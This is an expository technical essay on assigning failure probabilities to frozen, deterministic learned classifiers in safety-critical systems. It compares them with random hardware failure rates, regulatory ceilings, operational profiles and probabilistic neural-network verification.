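# Failure Probability of Deterministic Learned Classifiers Compared with Random Hardware Faults in Safety Analysis

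## Hardware that breaks and a network that is wrong on fixed inputs

Safety analysis works out how a machine could hurt people and how often. In aviation, road transport, railways and process plants, engineers compare the result with a numerical limit, which for the worst accidents can be as low as one event in a billion hours. They developed their methods for meeting these limits around physical parts, which crack, wear and burn out at unpredictable times. A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as camera images, into classes. Once trained, it gives the same answer to the same input every time, so it fails differently from a physical part. As manufacturers try to put learned components into aircraft, trains and cars, it has become a practical question whether such a program can have a failure probability and how to measure it.

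Suppose a vehicle has a forward camera and a program that detects signs. The camera's image chip fails after 4,000 hours of service, while a chip from the same batch in another vehicle runs for years. The program misses a sign that stands half in shadow in the late afternoon. It misses the sign again the next day in the same light, as does every copy of the program in other vehicles. Replacing the chip fixes the camera, but the same program still misses the sign when it runs on a new computer.

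The chip's breakdown is a *random hardware failure*, a physical breakdown or upset at an unpredictable time. Engineers describe such failures with a probability distribution over time. The missed sign is a *systematic failure*, which follows deterministically from a cause in the design and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Systematic failures are much older than machine learning. A routine that divides by the height above the runway is faulty in every copy from the day of delivery, though nobody notices until the first touchdown, when the height reaches zero and the routine crashes.

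### Failure rates and the exponential law

For random hardware failures the central quantity is the *failure rate*, λ: the expected number of failures per hour of operation of a component that is still working. Suppose λ stays the same throughout the component's service. In each short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the surviving components fails, so the surviving share R obeys dR/dt = −λR. Starting from R(0) = 1, the solution is

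R(t) = exp(−λt),

the probability that a component still works after t hours. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that no other lifetime distribution has a constant failure rate. The constancy has an odd consequence: a used part that still works is as good as a new one. Its chance of surviving the next t hours, given that it has already survived s hours, is exp(−λ(s+t)) / exp(−λs), which is again exp(−λt).

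Suppose the image chip has λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour and runs for 10,000 hours, a little over a year without a break. Then λt = 0.001, R = exp(−0.001) ≈ 0.9990, and the probability of a failure in that time is about 0.0009995, or one in a thousand. (When λt is small, the failure probability is very nearly λt, an approximation safety engineers often use.) A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with one such chip, would have about one chip failure on average over that period. The chip that stopped at 4,000 hours was among the roughly four in 10,000 that fail by then.

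The mean of this distribution is 1/λ, here ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. It is called the *mean time to failure* for a part that is never repaired, and the *mean time between failures*, or MTBF, for a part that returns to service after repair. ReliaSoft's *Limitations of the exponential distribution for reliability analysis* warns that people confuse the two because they coincide when the failure rate is constant. The mean expresses how rarely working chips fail during the years in which λ holds, and it is a mistake to read it as a lifespan. Under the exponential law only 37% of parts reach the mean, since exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, and real chips wear out long before a millennium has passed. To avoid powers of ten, chip makers use the *FIT* ("failures in time"), which Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* defines as the number of units failing per billion operating hours. One FIT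 is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the chip in the example has a rate of 100 FIT.

The assumption that λ is constant fits only the middle of a product's life. The failure rate follows a bathtub curve, high at first while weak units fail, then flat, then rising as materials degrade. The exponential law describes the flat stretch, where, according to NIST, most components spend most of their lives. For some causes the constant rate has a physical basis. Cosmic-ray particles arrive at a steady average rate, so the upsets they trigger do too. For other causes it is closer to a convenient assumption. An appendix by the National Academies traces the history of MIL-HDBK-217, the US military handbook for predicting the reliability of electronics, whose method came to assume exponential failure times and to fit one constant rate to each type of component. Its December 1965 revision gave every single-chip integrated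 circuit the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, which is 400 FIT. The constant-rate model has known weaknesses, but λ can be estimated by counting failures: if n units run for t hours with m failures, the average rate is m/(n·t). Two failures among 2,000 chips that each ran for 10,000 hours give 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### The ceilings that regulators set

A *safety objective* is the highest acceptable average probability of a hazardous event, usually per hour, per flight or per demand. For large aircraft in the United States, the official text is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration. It applies safety objectives to *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause, such as "loss of all displays". The maximum acceptable probability is lower for failure conditions with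 more severe effects.

| Failure condition | Effect | Ceiling, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

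The average is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur during the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total flying hours of those aircraft. For minor conditions, the FAA gives the figure only as a reference and does not require a calculation.

British regulators arrived at the figure 10⁻⁹ while drawing up the safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s. They based it on accident rates and rough assumptions rather than on what engineers could measure. As an FAA appendix recounts, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flying hours and estimated roughly that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. Systems should therefore cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour. Checking that total over every hazard at once proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure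 conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA does not treat its probability limits as exact, because component failure data are too rough. It applies each limit as "on the order of" the stated value, and a calculated probability up to three times the ceiling for a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition can still pass. But no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, no matter how improbable that failure is, and meeting the probability limit is only part of the evidence for compliance.

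The severity of a failure depends on what other safeguards are in place. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines an aircraft braking aid that uses a learned detector to spot "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis at an airport. It adopts an earlier assessment that classes a lost alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the alert only helps a distracted crew. The limit would be stricter if the aircraft relied on the detector alone.

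Industrial plant follows IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission that grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). A function that works continuously or often, such as speed control on a machine, has a failure limit per hour. A function that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, has a failure limit per *demand*, meaning each time it is needed. The upper limits below follow Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, and each level covers the range from its upper limit down to a tenth of that limit.

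| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rarely needed) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column has much larger numbers than the other column, but it applies only to functions needed no more than about once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one demand a year at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. At one demand a year, the two columns roughly agree on every row.

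Goldman and Tsotsos give a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, sets the same value as its target for random hardware failures at ASIL D, the strictest of its four integrity levels. In the FAA's text, the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a failure condition, which normally takes several component failures to bring about. Goldman and Tsotsos read it loosely when they describe it as a limit on each key component.

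### Why software has an assurance level

In practice, engineers count only hardware failures against the probability ceilings, although the ceilings seem to cover errors too, since errors can also lead to a failure condition. The FAA defines an *error* as a mistake by a person, for instance in requirements, design or implementation, and says that errors "may cause failures" but are not failures themselves. A programming mistake therefore has no failure rate λ and is left out of the probability calculation.

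Engineers could once find and correct the design mistakes in simple equipment, such as a relay circuit, by testing it in all its states. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. A routine with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, and running them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. For complex systems, the FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. The amount of work required depends on how severe the consequences of a malfunction would be.

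ARP4761A, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment, covers the analysis that grades failure conditions and assigns safety objectives to the parts of the aircraft. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, contains the objectives that developers must meet at each level, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to Level E for software with no effect on safety. These objectives involve reviews, traceable requirements and tests that exercise the code's structure. A *development assurance level* thus describes how rigorous a process is and has no failure rate attached. Level A means that the software has gone through the most demanding process on the list, and that its function is one whose hardware would have to meet 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to Pai, the software guidelines intentionally avoid quantitative reliability, and in conventional aircraft engineers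 have divided up and verified numerical objectives for hardware only. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, explains in its *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is "no agreed way" of calculating a failure rate for design errors.

The difficulty is partly one of principle. Software does not age, so hours of running are the wrong basis for a failure rate. A bug triggered when the height above the runway is zero appears on every flight, while an equally careless bug in the handling of 29 February appears once in four years. How often each bug does harm depends on how often its trigger occurs, and programmers have little control over that. Because the development process produces no failure rate, nobody can directly check whether a given assurance level keeps dangerous software failures below the ceiling that hardware must meet. Regulators accept the process as a proxy.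 It is based on written requirements, and any departure from them is a mistake that someone can find and correct.

### The trained classifier as a fixed function

A trained classifier is a function f from a space of inputs X to a space of answers Y. For a colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, the input is a list of 4.32 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, and the answer may be "No Entry sign" or "no sign". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that determine f, until its answers fit the labelled examples. The developers then freeze the weights and install the result. Pai calls such a model *static*, and *deterministic* in the sense that identical inputs always produce identical responses. If g is the function that gives the right answer for every input, then f is wrong wherever f(x) differs from g(x), and it is wrong every time that input occurs. These errors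 are systematic in the same sense as the division by zero.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French industry and research groups, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical solutions essentially deterministic. This is consistent with calling a trained classifier deterministic, because chance enters during development, and the function f installed in the vehicle is fixed. Chance affects which examples the developers collect and, usually, the starting weights and the order of training. A second run with the same recipe yields a somewhat different f, which is wrong on somewhat different inputs.

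The function f always gives the same output for the same pixel values, but two photographs of a sign rarely have identical pixel values. Even when they are taken from roughly the same spot, they differ because of sensor noise, passing clouds and centimetre-scale changes in the vehicle's position. When the detector misses the shadowed sign day after day, f is wrong on all those slightly different images. Moving the camera a little may produce an image that f classifies correctly, so the detector can look erratic to the driver even though f is deterministic.

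The description also leaves out several kinds of system. Some models keep learning in service, so their function changes over time. Delseny and colleagues set these aside and consider only models whose learning ends before the system enters service. Other models, including many text generators, draw their output at random from a set of candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. Even a frozen classifier may change slightly between processors, because computer arithmetic rounds. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Chips that add up a network's products in different orders can therefore get scores that differ in the last digits. The difference almost never matters, but if an image's score lies right at the decision threshold, one processor may report a sign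 and another may not. Delseny and colleagues list floating-point effects among the known concerns of implementation, along with variable response times, which matter because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the braking point. They do not pursue either concern.

The computer that runs the network can also have random hardware failures. For example, a cosmic-ray particle can flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights, and the computer then computes some function other than f until someone reloads the weights. These failures have their own rate λ, and they add to the errors f makes when the hardware works correctly.

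A simple monitor can detect a dead image chip because the chip sends no picture, but a wrong classification has the same form as a right one and raises no alarm. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, an analysis of how regulators approve such software, counts malfunction and unintended function as failures alongside loss of function, and says the first two are often more serious.

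A learned classifier fits neither tradition well. It has no λ, because nothing in f wears out. Development assurance is also a poor fit, because it depends on finding errors and removing them. The specification of a learned component is a set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, and such a set can never cover every input. The report concludes that perception systems built this way "will never be perfect" and that they make more of their mistakes in uncommon situations. Their error rates are not tiny, either. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, Goldman and Tsotsos put the best classifiers at about 99% accuracy, even when the correct label only has to be among the model's five best guesses. Developers can retrain on the failures they find, but this produces a new function with errors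 of its own.

An engineer who applied only the software rule would therefore approve a part that is certain to be wrong on some inputs, without a list of which ones. Pai expects aviation authorities to require numerical safety objectives for learned components in addition to assurance levels. The number would have to come from how often inputs on which f is wrong occur in operation, as with the 29 February bug.

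## How a fixed network can have a probability of failure

How often a frozen classifier fails depends on which inputs it gets wrong and how often those inputs occur. The developers determine which inputs it gets wrong when they freeze the weights, even though nobody can list them all. Those inputs then occur by chance, at a rate that depends on where and how people use the machine.

### The sum that defines p

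The *error region* is the set of inputs on which the trained classifier f gives a wrong answer. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use, and Pr(x) is the probability it gives to the input x. The *error probability per input*, p, is

p = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] · Pr(x).

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The sum runs over every possible input, but only those in the error region add to it. So p is the probability that an input drawn from the operational profile falls in the error region.

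A toy camera with two pixels, each black or white, can produce four images. Suppose that in its present position these occur with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that the network f is wrong only on the rarest. Then the probability of failure is p = 0 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. If someone moves the camera to a place where all four images are equally common, p becomes 0.25. The network is the same in both places and always gives the same answer to the same image, so the only randomness is in which image the camera produces.

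Machine learning researchers call this quantity the *generalisation error*. They score each answer with a loss, and the generalisation error is the expected loss on a new input. The simplest loss, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is 1 × Pr(wrong) + 0 × Pr(right) = Pr(wrong), which is p. Delseny and colleagues give the general formula under the name "risk", and add that this statistical risk is unrelated to risk in the safety sense.

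The two quantities are equal only if both refer to the same distribution of inputs. Machine learning researchers usually measure error on images from the same collection as the training images. An accuracy of 99% on ImageNet means an error rate of 0.01 on ImageNet photographs, and that rate may be far from p on a country road in November. Delseny and colleagues expect performance to be worse in operation than on the dataset.

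The analyst also has to decide which errors count. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a component that decides whether an image shows a stop sign. The dangerous error is missing a sign without flagging the result as doubtful. This error can occur only when the image contains a stop sign, so the profile covers images of stop signs on German public roads. The example target is 0.002 for the share of these images in which the component misses the sign without a warning. A component that reported stop signs everywhere would meet this target but make the car brake constantly. False alarms therefore need a separate p, with a different profile and usually a less strict limit.

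### The same weights on two roads

Suppose a sign detector is wrong whenever low sun shines on wet tarmac and right on everything else. Such images make up one in a million of those the camera takes at site A, a dry inland town, and one in a thousand at site B, a coastal road that runs west through frequent showers. The detector's probability of failure per image is therefore p = 10⁻⁶ at site A and p = 10⁻³ at site B, although its weights are the same at both.

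A real detector also makes other mistakes. If it is wrong on one in 10,000 of the remaining images at both sites, p is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ at A and 1.1 × 10⁻³ at B, and the ratio shrinks from a thousand to about eleven. The site affects p most when a network makes nearly all its errors under conditions that are common in one place and rare in another.

Both roads may lie inside the same *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the classifier is meant to work. These conditions might include wet roads and low sun, with no indication of how often the two occur together. Two operators who both stay within the domain can therefore have very different values of p.

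The errors at site B also cluster in time. When a car drives into the evening sun after a shower, the network may misclassify a hundred images in a row and then make no errors for weeks. The long-run share is still one in a thousand, but the chance of misclassifying the next image is close to 1 just after an error and close to 0 on a cloudy morning. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, reports the same pattern in conventional programs. He found evidence that the inputs that trigger a defect form a contiguous "blob" in the input space. When successive inputs resemble each other, the failure probability therefore varies, and if the inputs follow a random walk, it falls as the time since the last failure grows. So p is an average over the whole profile, and treating every image as an independent draw with chance p is a further assumption.

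### Failure regions in ordinary software

Software reliability researchers developed this way of thinking for conventional programs, decades before anyone wanted to certify a neural network. Each defect in a program causes failures on some set of inputs, and the operational profile determines how often those inputs occur in use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual contrast between random and systematic failures "very misleading". He says "systematic" describes only the fixed link between an input and the wrong result that a fault produces. Users still see a series of failures over time and cannot know when the next triggering input will arrive. Littlewood concludes that probabilistic measures are unavoidable for systematic failures too, although the detailed models usually differ from those for hardware.

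Faults differ greatly in how often users encounter them. Littlewood cites figures that Adams published in 1984, based on problem reports for large IBM systems, to explain why debugging brings ever smaller gains. Developers tend to find and repair the frequent faults first, so later repairs remove rarer ones. Adams sorted the faults of nine products into eight classes by the average time a fault would take to show itself. A fault in the most active class appeared about once in 19 months of use, and one in the rarest class about once in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. Roughly a third of the faults in every product belonged to the rarest class, and about 1% or fewer to the most active. The number of faults in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails. Almost no single owner would encounter a given fault in the rarest class, but across 10,000 machines it would appear about every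 six months.

On this view, reliability is a property of a program together with its environment. Littlewood gives the example of operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. He adds that reliability models could not use test results from one environment to predict how a program would perform in another.

British nuclear engineers applied the approach to the primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor, which relies on software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The target was modest because the reactor has other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

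### Four things called "random"

Much of the disagreement over whether a network's errors are random arises because people use "random" for several sources of variation. The definition of p uses only the variation in which inputs arrive. The sampling of training data, noise in sensors and labels, and the assessor's ignorance each give a different probability.

The *draw of training data* determines which network the developers get. Suppose a team runs the same training recipe ten times, each time on a freshly collected set of examples. At one site, the ten networks have values of p between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, with a mean of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The mean is useful for comparing recipes, but the team installs only one network, and every vehicle in the fleet has that network's p, whether it is the best or the worst of the ten. The draw resembles variation between batches of chips, except that the whole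 fleet comes from a single batch. Many theorems in learning theory hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". That probability is over this draw, so it concerns what could have happened during development.

Sensor noise is already part of the profile, because it helps determine which image arrives. If a third of the pictures that a waiting car takes of one sign fall in the error region because of noise, the chance of an error at that spot is one in three. Label noise is more complicated, because some images do not determine the right answer. A distant grey shape, for instance, may be a sign on some occasions and a dustbin on others. For such images, the term 1[f(x) is wrong] becomes the probability that the truth differs from f(x), which may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the best possible classifier makes some errors on them, and statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes risk.

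A mislabelled test image distorts the measurement of p but leaves p itself unchanged. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every mislabelled image hides a dangerous error, and add the share of wrong labels to the measured error. If one label in a thousand is wrong, this addition alone uses up half of their target of 0.002.

The last of the four is the *assessor's ignorance*. Nobody knows p exactly, because nobody has a complete list of errors or a perfect description of the profile. When an engineer reports that p is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, the 10⁻³ is a bound on the network's failure probability at that site, and the 95% is how often the engineer's method would give a true statement. More testing reduces the ignorance but does not change p. Delseny and colleagues make a related distinction between frequentist probabilities, which are shares in repeated trials, and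 Bayesian probabilities, which can also express a degree of belief. They note that very rare events cannot be measured by counting how often they occur, so analysts estimate their probabilities by combining component failure data with assumptions about how failures spread through the system.

### Whether systematic errors may have probabilities

Some engineers reject assigning failure probabilities to deterministic software. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Tudor (2015) told Littlewood that he had been wrong for over 30 years. Tudor argued that if a program always fails in the same circumstances, "it either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't." On this view, software's reliability can only be 1 or 0.

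For a single, completely specified input, Tudor is right. At site B, the chance of an error is 1 when the sun is low and the road is wet, and 0 otherwise. But "the context of use" covers all the inputs that arrive over months, and the detector works on some of them and fails on others. A failure share of 10⁻³ means that it fails on one in a thousand. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes the general point that a probability depends on how the circumstances are described. His example is a healthy man of 60 who is about to take two steps forward. The man's chance of dying is close to 100% on the unprotected edge of a 50-storey roof, depends on the timing of the trams at a tram stop, and is tiny on his own lawn.

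The crack that stops an image chip also follows from physical causes, so determinism does not distinguish software from hardware. Engineers describe the crack's timing with a probability because too many influences act on the chip to describe them all. Schäbe gives this reason for using probability in reliability work in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*. If determinism ruled out a probability for wet roads at sunset, it would also rule one out for the chip.

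*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) offers a better objection. Many software reliability models treat executions as a *Bernoulli process*, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success each time, like tosses of one coin. Daniels and Tudor argue that most software breaks this assumption because it keeps state from one run to the next. In their example, a program with a 16-bit counter runs correctly 65,535 times, then the counter wraps round to zero and the next run is certain to fail. Just before the failure, an assessor would have had great confidence in the program because of its past successes.

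Ladkin replies that the example never defines a trial. If each trial starts from the same known state, with the memory reset, earlier runs cannot affect it. He agrees that without the reset the runs are not Bernoulli trials. A classifier with fixed weights and no memory of previous images meets this condition by construction. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might hold for a software interlock without internal state. The objection is stronger for a tracker that carries information from frame to frame, because its input has to include that information.

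A program's surroundings can change as well as its memory. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a 29 February bug. It starts on 1 March 2016, has run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. Littlewood and Strigini answer that leaving out some of the dates on which a program will run is a textbook sampling mistake and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin also doubts that any sound model would have produced high confidence in the program, because it had never received the input that made it fail.

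The reply is sound for dates, since everyone can see that the date is an input and that the calendar contains leap days. It is weaker for images, because nobody has a list of all the properties of a street scene that affect a network's answer. An assessor may carefully sample rain, darkness and fog and never think of low sun on wet tarmac. The value of p is the same whether or not anyone has thought of that condition, but a test that omits the condition will not reveal its effect. Daniels and Tudor have therefore found a serious weakness in the evidence for p, but not in its definition.

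Littlewood and Strigini make the same distinction when they sort such objections into misuse of a model, validity of the model and adequacy of the evidence. Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ per hour by statistical testing before a system enters service. Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on process standards such as DO-178C, backed by mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. They cite nearly 30 years of service in which no airliner was lost with passengers on board because such software failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. Daniels and Tudor's approach also transfers poorly to a learned classifier, because nobody has a complete specification to prove the network against.

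In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) considers techniques from hardware safety "inapplicable" to machine learning models. She mainly criticizes *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, using measured failure rates for the parts. She argues that software fails because of its design, so measuring it as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and will not uncover the design problems behind the failures. She adds that machine learning models behave non-deterministically.

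Khlaaf's argument from non-determinism does not apply to a frozen classifier, though it does apply to many of the text generators she also has in mind. Her argument about design problems is stronger. A value of p does not explain why the detector fails in low sun, and a team that only watches p could miss an easy repair. But this is a reason to look for causes as well as measure p, and the safety argument of Kläs and colleagues includes both. In one branch, developers show that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable, and in the other, they show that the remaining failure probability meets a target. Khlaaf also does not reject probabilities for all systematic failures. She defines risk by severity and likelihood, and in one example she gives a language model's biased output a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. Her objection holds against assigning a failure rate λ to the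 network's weights, but not against the error probability p, which does not imply that anything in the network wears out.

Delseny and colleagues describe all machine learning models as "stochastic by nature" and therefore subject to random as well as systematic errors. They conclude that present software standards do not fit learned components and that the specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware parts. They base this on a model's sensitivity to small changes in its training data, but such changes can no longer affect the model once developers freeze its weights. They also describe random errors as producing different values when the same measurement is repeated, whereas a frozen classifier gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. An error rate still belongs in the specification because inputs arrive at random, and this would be true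 even if training involved no chance.

Schäbe takes a middle position in a 2025 article that covers only hardware. He writes that a systematic failure is deterministic in the sense that it has one definite cause, but the environment triggers that cause at a random time. He also says that nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models because no one knows how, but the testing of Sizewell B's software is a counterexample. According to Schäbe, the measures against systematic failures in safety standards serve to make them rare enough to ignore compared with random failures. Standards committees compiled these measures from experience, and he knows of no proof that they are sufficient.

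This way of dealing with systematic failures does not work for a learned classifier, because developers cannot make its errors rare enough to ignore. Safety targets apply to a whole function, such as stopping at a junction, and the function misses its target if systematic faults cause too many failures, however reliable the hardware is. Some faults will remain in any learned component, so Kläs and colleagues propose to forecast how often these faults will become active and to count the result against the target. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, similarly propose using an upper bound on the classifier's generalisation error to calculate the probability of each hazard. They concede that the theoretical bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors.

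Forecasting gives a safety engineer a quantity with the right meaning, namely how often the function will fail in use. However, it depends on having an operational profile, and the definition of p can fail without one.

### When there is no profile to average over

A profile may drift as towns resurface roads, sign designs change, and new kinds of vehicle appear. The probability of failure then varies with time, p(t), because Pr(x) changes while the error region stays the same. An average over a period still makes sense if the changes repeat. Suppose that low sun on wet tarmac occurs only in two winter months and makes up 0.6% of the images then. The average over a year is 10⁻³, and the aircraft ceilings are averages of the same kind. But a car driven only in those two months has a p six times higher. If the changes do not repeat, last year's average is only a guess at next year's.

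Kläs and colleagues put a number on this. Let q be the share of inputs that fall outside the intended scope, which in their example is public roads in Germany. A car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume the worst, that the component fails on all of it:

p ≤ p(in scope) × (1 − q) + q.

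With q = 0.0005 and a target of 0.002, the error probability inside the scope must be at most about 0.0015. If q reaches 0.002, even a perfect component misses the target. A satellite position check can lower q. If half of the out-of-scope images come from cars abroad and the check catches 99% of those, q falls to about 0.00025. These figures are illustrative. In practice, q comes from fleet data and expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues let it rise with time, so the margin shrinks as the component ages even though its weights stay the same.

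The worst-case assumption makes a strict target hard to meet. For a target of 10⁻⁶, fewer than one image in a million could come from outside the scope undetected, and an expert's estimate of that proportion would have to be credible at that level.

Moving a system to a new environment can change its operating conditions more abruptly than drift does. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 and was lost because it flew a different path. The software's years of good behaviour were evidence about its reliability on the old path. Schäbe distinguishes two dangers in such a move. The new conditions may change the probability distribution, as a heavier load does for a mechanical part, or they may remove the basis for having one at all. His example of the second is a device with no protection against the high voltage of a railway's power supply, which fails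 as soon as that voltage reaches it.

That example seems to fit the definition of p better than he allows. A device that always fails under high voltage has a failure probability of 1 under that condition, just like the sign detector in low sun, and the uncertainty is in how often high voltage occurs. His other example, a hacker, is harder to fit to the definition. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs in the error region, however rare they are in normal use, so the input frequencies of ordinary traffic no longer apply.

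Hardware failure rates also depend on the environment. Kaindl and Kramer suggest treating a classifier's context as engineers treat temperature, with a separate probability for each context. They would use one distribution for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city. The comparison helps, but engineers have tested formulas for how heat shortens a chip's life, so they can adjust a rate measured at 40 °C for use at 80 °C. No such formula exists for moving a network from the highway to the city. An assessor who knows only the total p from the highway has to measure again in the city. If the assessor also knows the error probability under each condition, they could recalculate p instead, provided the city has no condition that the highway lacked.

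## Measuring the volume of input space where a network errs

Because the weights are frozen, an assessor can run the network on any input without waiting for conditions such as low sun on a wet road to occur. A small network can process billions of inputs in a few minutes. However, measuring the error region directly requires a program that can recognise errors, and nobody has a formula for the right answer to every image. Researchers therefore choose a property that a program can check and a limited region of input space in which to check it.

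The *violation volume* V is the fraction of a bounded region R, under a stated distribution, on which the network f breaks a required property:

V = ∫ 1[f breaks the property at x] · u(x) dx, taken over R.

Here u(x) is the density of the stated distribution. Many studies make it uniform, so V is the share of R's volume where the network violates the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) calls this share the violation rate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the same integral with other input distributions as well. V has the same form as the error probability p, but equals it only if R contains every input that the system meets, u is the operational profile, and the property is that the answer is right.

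ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. One required property is that when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft itself, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the least favoured advice. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property for some inputs.

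For image classifiers, the usual property is local. R contains all images that differ from one correctly classified photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the network must give them all the same answer as the photograph. This assumes that changes of up to ε per pixel are too small to alter the right answer.

### Splitting the region into boxes

For example, a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, might violate its required property whenever the inputs sum to more than 1.5. The violating inputs form a triangle of area 0.125 in one corner of the square. An assessor who does not know this can still calculate limits on the sum for a whole box of inputs at once. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, their sum is at most 1, so the whole box is safe.

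Cutting the square into four equal boxes shows that three are safe. In the fourth, where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, the sum runs from 1 to 2, so the box is undecided and V lies between 0 and 0.25. Cutting that box into four gives one safe box, one that violates the property throughout and two undecided ones, so V lies between 0.0625 and 0.1875. Cutting the undecided boxes again narrows the range to between about 0.094 and 0.156.

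For a real network, the program passes the lower and upper limits of a box through the layers one by one. The resulting output limits are usually wider than the true range, so some boxes stay undecided even though every input in them is safe. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by using a formal verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. For each box, they check whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If either answer is no, the box is finished. Otherwise they cut it in half and check each half. In their worked example, a two-input network on a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the property.

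Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, add up the probability of the finished boxes instead of their volume. Their program works first on the undecided boxes with the highest probability. At every stage it has lower and upper limits for V that hold with certainty rather than with some level of confidence. It can therefore stop as soon as the upper limit falls below the target. On one set of ACAS Xu problems it took 21 seconds on average, against 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Boetius, Leue and Sutter acknowledge that the limits are not fully guaranteed because the calculation does not yet allow for floating-point rounding.

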